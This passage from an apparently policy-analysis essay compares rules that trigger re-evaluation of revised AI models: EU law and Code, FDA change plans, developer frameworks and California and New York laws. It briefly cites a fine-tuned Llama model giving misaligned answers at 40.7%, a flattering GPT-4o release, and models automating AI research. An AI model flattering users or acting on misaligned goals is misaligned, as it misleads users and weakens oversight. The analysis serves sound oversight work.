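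The reference can also be a model from before July 2025 that never went through the Code's assessment. This option matters less each year, because few new frontier models will score at or below such an old model on every benchmark. If a reference loses its status, perhaps after a serious incident, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Requiring every revised model to be compared with one that outsiders have evaluated would close most of the gap. In the example, A would remain the reference until outsiders had evaluated a later model, and C would fail.

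### High-risk systems and other companies' models

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

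For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The exemption resembles an FDA plan, but the Act doesn't prescribe a protocol or an impact assessment in the same detail. Providers of many high-risk systems do the first assessment themselves, so no regulator approves the list of changes.

Both articles refer to the first assessment rather than the previous version. A company that retrains a hiring tool each month can't avoid the rule by showing that this month's version resembles last month's. These articles don't cover most chatbots, because the duty applies only to systems with a high-risk use.

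The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications reached this level at the time. When the original developer continues to train its own model, the guidelines regard the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue regardless of how much compute it uses.

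### What developers require of themselves

The three largest US developers of frontier models once tied new evaluations to growth in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's multiple was four and Google DeepMind's was six, and both also evaluated models every three months to catch gains from further training.

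Anthropic changed its three-month limit to six in October 2024 and removed both triggers in February 2026. Under the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. It doesn't publish one for each release. Two events require a separate analysis in between:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
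- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model analysed before, either by acting on its own harmful goals or by automating AI research. The analysis is then due within 30 days.

A series of small improvements could avoid the first of these indefinitely. If Anthropic analyses the relevant risks in the system card for each release, that release counts as already analysed, and the next one only has to avoid being significantly more capable than it. The regular Risk Report limits this, because within six months Anthropic has to assess the overall risk of whatever it is serving.

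Whether a capability trigger has been met also depends on who judges it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an Anthropic filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, defined as AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

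Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data. If well-informed evaluators can disagree about a frontier model, they may well disagree about whether a revision is "significantly" more capable.

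OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires a capability evaluation for every frontier model the company plans to release. A distilled model or a small update needs one only if it shows unexpectedly large gains. A significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also requires a new evaluation if the earlier reports no longer apply. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adopted it nine days before the flattering version of GPT-4o began to reach users, and the framework did not require a new evaluation for a change in the model's manner.

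The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in 2023. OpenAI still referred to the 2025 version when it rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September. The rewrite might move some checks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses strengthening safeguards at every stage of training, and a trigger tied to public release doesn't cover those stages.

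Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires a risk assessment when the company first deploys a new frontier model externally. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A later version that performs no better but behaves worse doesn't meet either condition.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

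The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough to require a report, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. Outsiders can compare these definitions, but a developer could write a narrow one. It could also measure each change against the previous version, since the law doesn't specify which "existing" model it means.

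New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach after amendments in 2026. These laws mainly require disclosure, so a developer could publish poor results for a revised model and still release it.

OpenAI handles the legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal compute thresholds, so a revision could need attention under one framework but not the other.

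### Testing the triggers

The table shows which kinds of change can lead to a new assessment or report under each rule.

| Rule | Compute | Time | Capability | Behaviour | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules and change plans | No | No | Change outside the plan that could affect safety or effectiveness | Same | New intended use |
| EU Code | Provider may choose it for lighter tests | Every 6 months for the most capable models, if changed | Material change | Material change in propensities | Material change |
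| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | Unplanned change that affects compliance | Same | New intended purpose |
| Commission guideline on others' models | More than a third of the original | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No longer | Every 3–6 months | Significantly more capable | Only for greater risks from internal models | Mostly through the internal-model rule |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | No | New frontier model, or unexpectedly large gains | No | Significant change in deployment |
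| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | No | New capabilities or materially better performance | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Sets which models are covered | No | Developer defines it | Developer defines it | Developer defines it |

The fine-tuning experiment on Llama 3.3 described earlier, in which risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers to 40.7%, is a hard case for rules on revalidation. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If the fine-tuning data came to 3 million tokens, the revision used about one five-millionth of the original compute.

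This revision falls far below every compute trigger. A company would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the Commission's one-third threshold. Using effective compute wouldn't help, because it tracks skill and this training added none.

A time trigger would eventually lead to a review of the revision. If reviews are six months apart and the revision arrives at a random time, the average wait for the next review is three months. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days, so a six-monthly review would have had less than a 3% chance of falling within that period.

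Triggers based on capability would miss the revision. Fine-tuning of this kind can lower a model's scores, and lower scores on dangerous skills make a model look safer under the second of the EU's three tests. The third test should exclude the model, but only if the provider knows that the model's propensities have changed. As with OpenAI's use of "comparable", someone must therefore show a difference before the model has to be validated again. Triggers based on use would also miss the revision, because the users and tools stay the same.

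Triggers based on behaviour would catch the change if someone measured the behaviour. A provider can't know that a model's propensities have changed materially until it tests them, and the Code lets the provider choose when to run the lighter tests. A provider that runs a broad behavioural test on every revision would notice a rate of 40.7% within the first few dozen answers. A provider that waits to test until it has used a certain amount of compute or a certain time has passed would release the model before testing it.

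The FDA's rules work better for narrow devices because they cover everything in the device and the manufacturer can test nearly everything it does. Fine-tuning on data the plan doesn't mention would fall outside the plan, however little computing it took. The rules also cover changes to the surrounding software. None of the frontier developers' triggers mentions system prompts, although one added line lowered Claude Code's score by 3%. OpenAI's "significant change in deployment conditions" might cover a major new feature, but probably not a sentence about the length of answers.

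### How strict the rules should be

The main argument for light rules is that validation takes time and users may need the revision. Suppose a fault harms 20 people a day, a short test of the repair takes 2 days, and a full validation takes 21. The fault would harm 380 more people during the full validation than during the short test. If an undetected new fault would harm 5,000 people before the developer noticed it, the full validation is worth the wait only if it lowers the chance of such a fault by more than 7.6 percentage points. When a revision only adds a feature, the delay harms nobody, so a much smaller reduction would justify full validation. But a rule that lets repairs through faster gives developers a reason to call every revision a repair.

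Requiring validation more often can also make each validation less thorough. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that the extra days improved the results because staff had more time to draw out what the model could do. Anthropic gave this as a reason for extending the interval to six months. The point is plausible, since a weak test that finds nothing can do more harm than no test if people rely on it, though Anthropic had an interest in a looser rule.

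Strict rules may also lead developers to save up changes for one large release, which makes faults harder to trace. Under light rules, a developer that can decide which revisions are too small to require validation can avoid it by dividing a large change into parts.

The main argument for strictness is that nearly all these rules let the company that wants to release a revision judge whether it is material, significant or substantial. The GPT-4o episode and the disagreement between METR and Anthropic suggest that such judgements can be wrong even when a company tries to be careful. External review is rarely mandatory. Anthropic requires it when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the choice of reviewers, can request a review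 in other cases, but that review may stay private.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside each company. These evaluators could see small revisions that never reach a published report and question a company's decision that a change was immaterial. Monitoring can cover part of the remaining risk, but OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

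The rules could require an automated test of 2,000 varied prompts, which costs little, on every revision, including changes to system prompts. Whether full validation is needed could then depend on how far the results have moved from the validated baseline, with a maximum interval of six months in case the test has missed something. The EU Code already has both lighter and full checks, as well as the interval. It would need to require the automated test for every revision, instead of letting providers choose what triggers it, and to specify the baseline.
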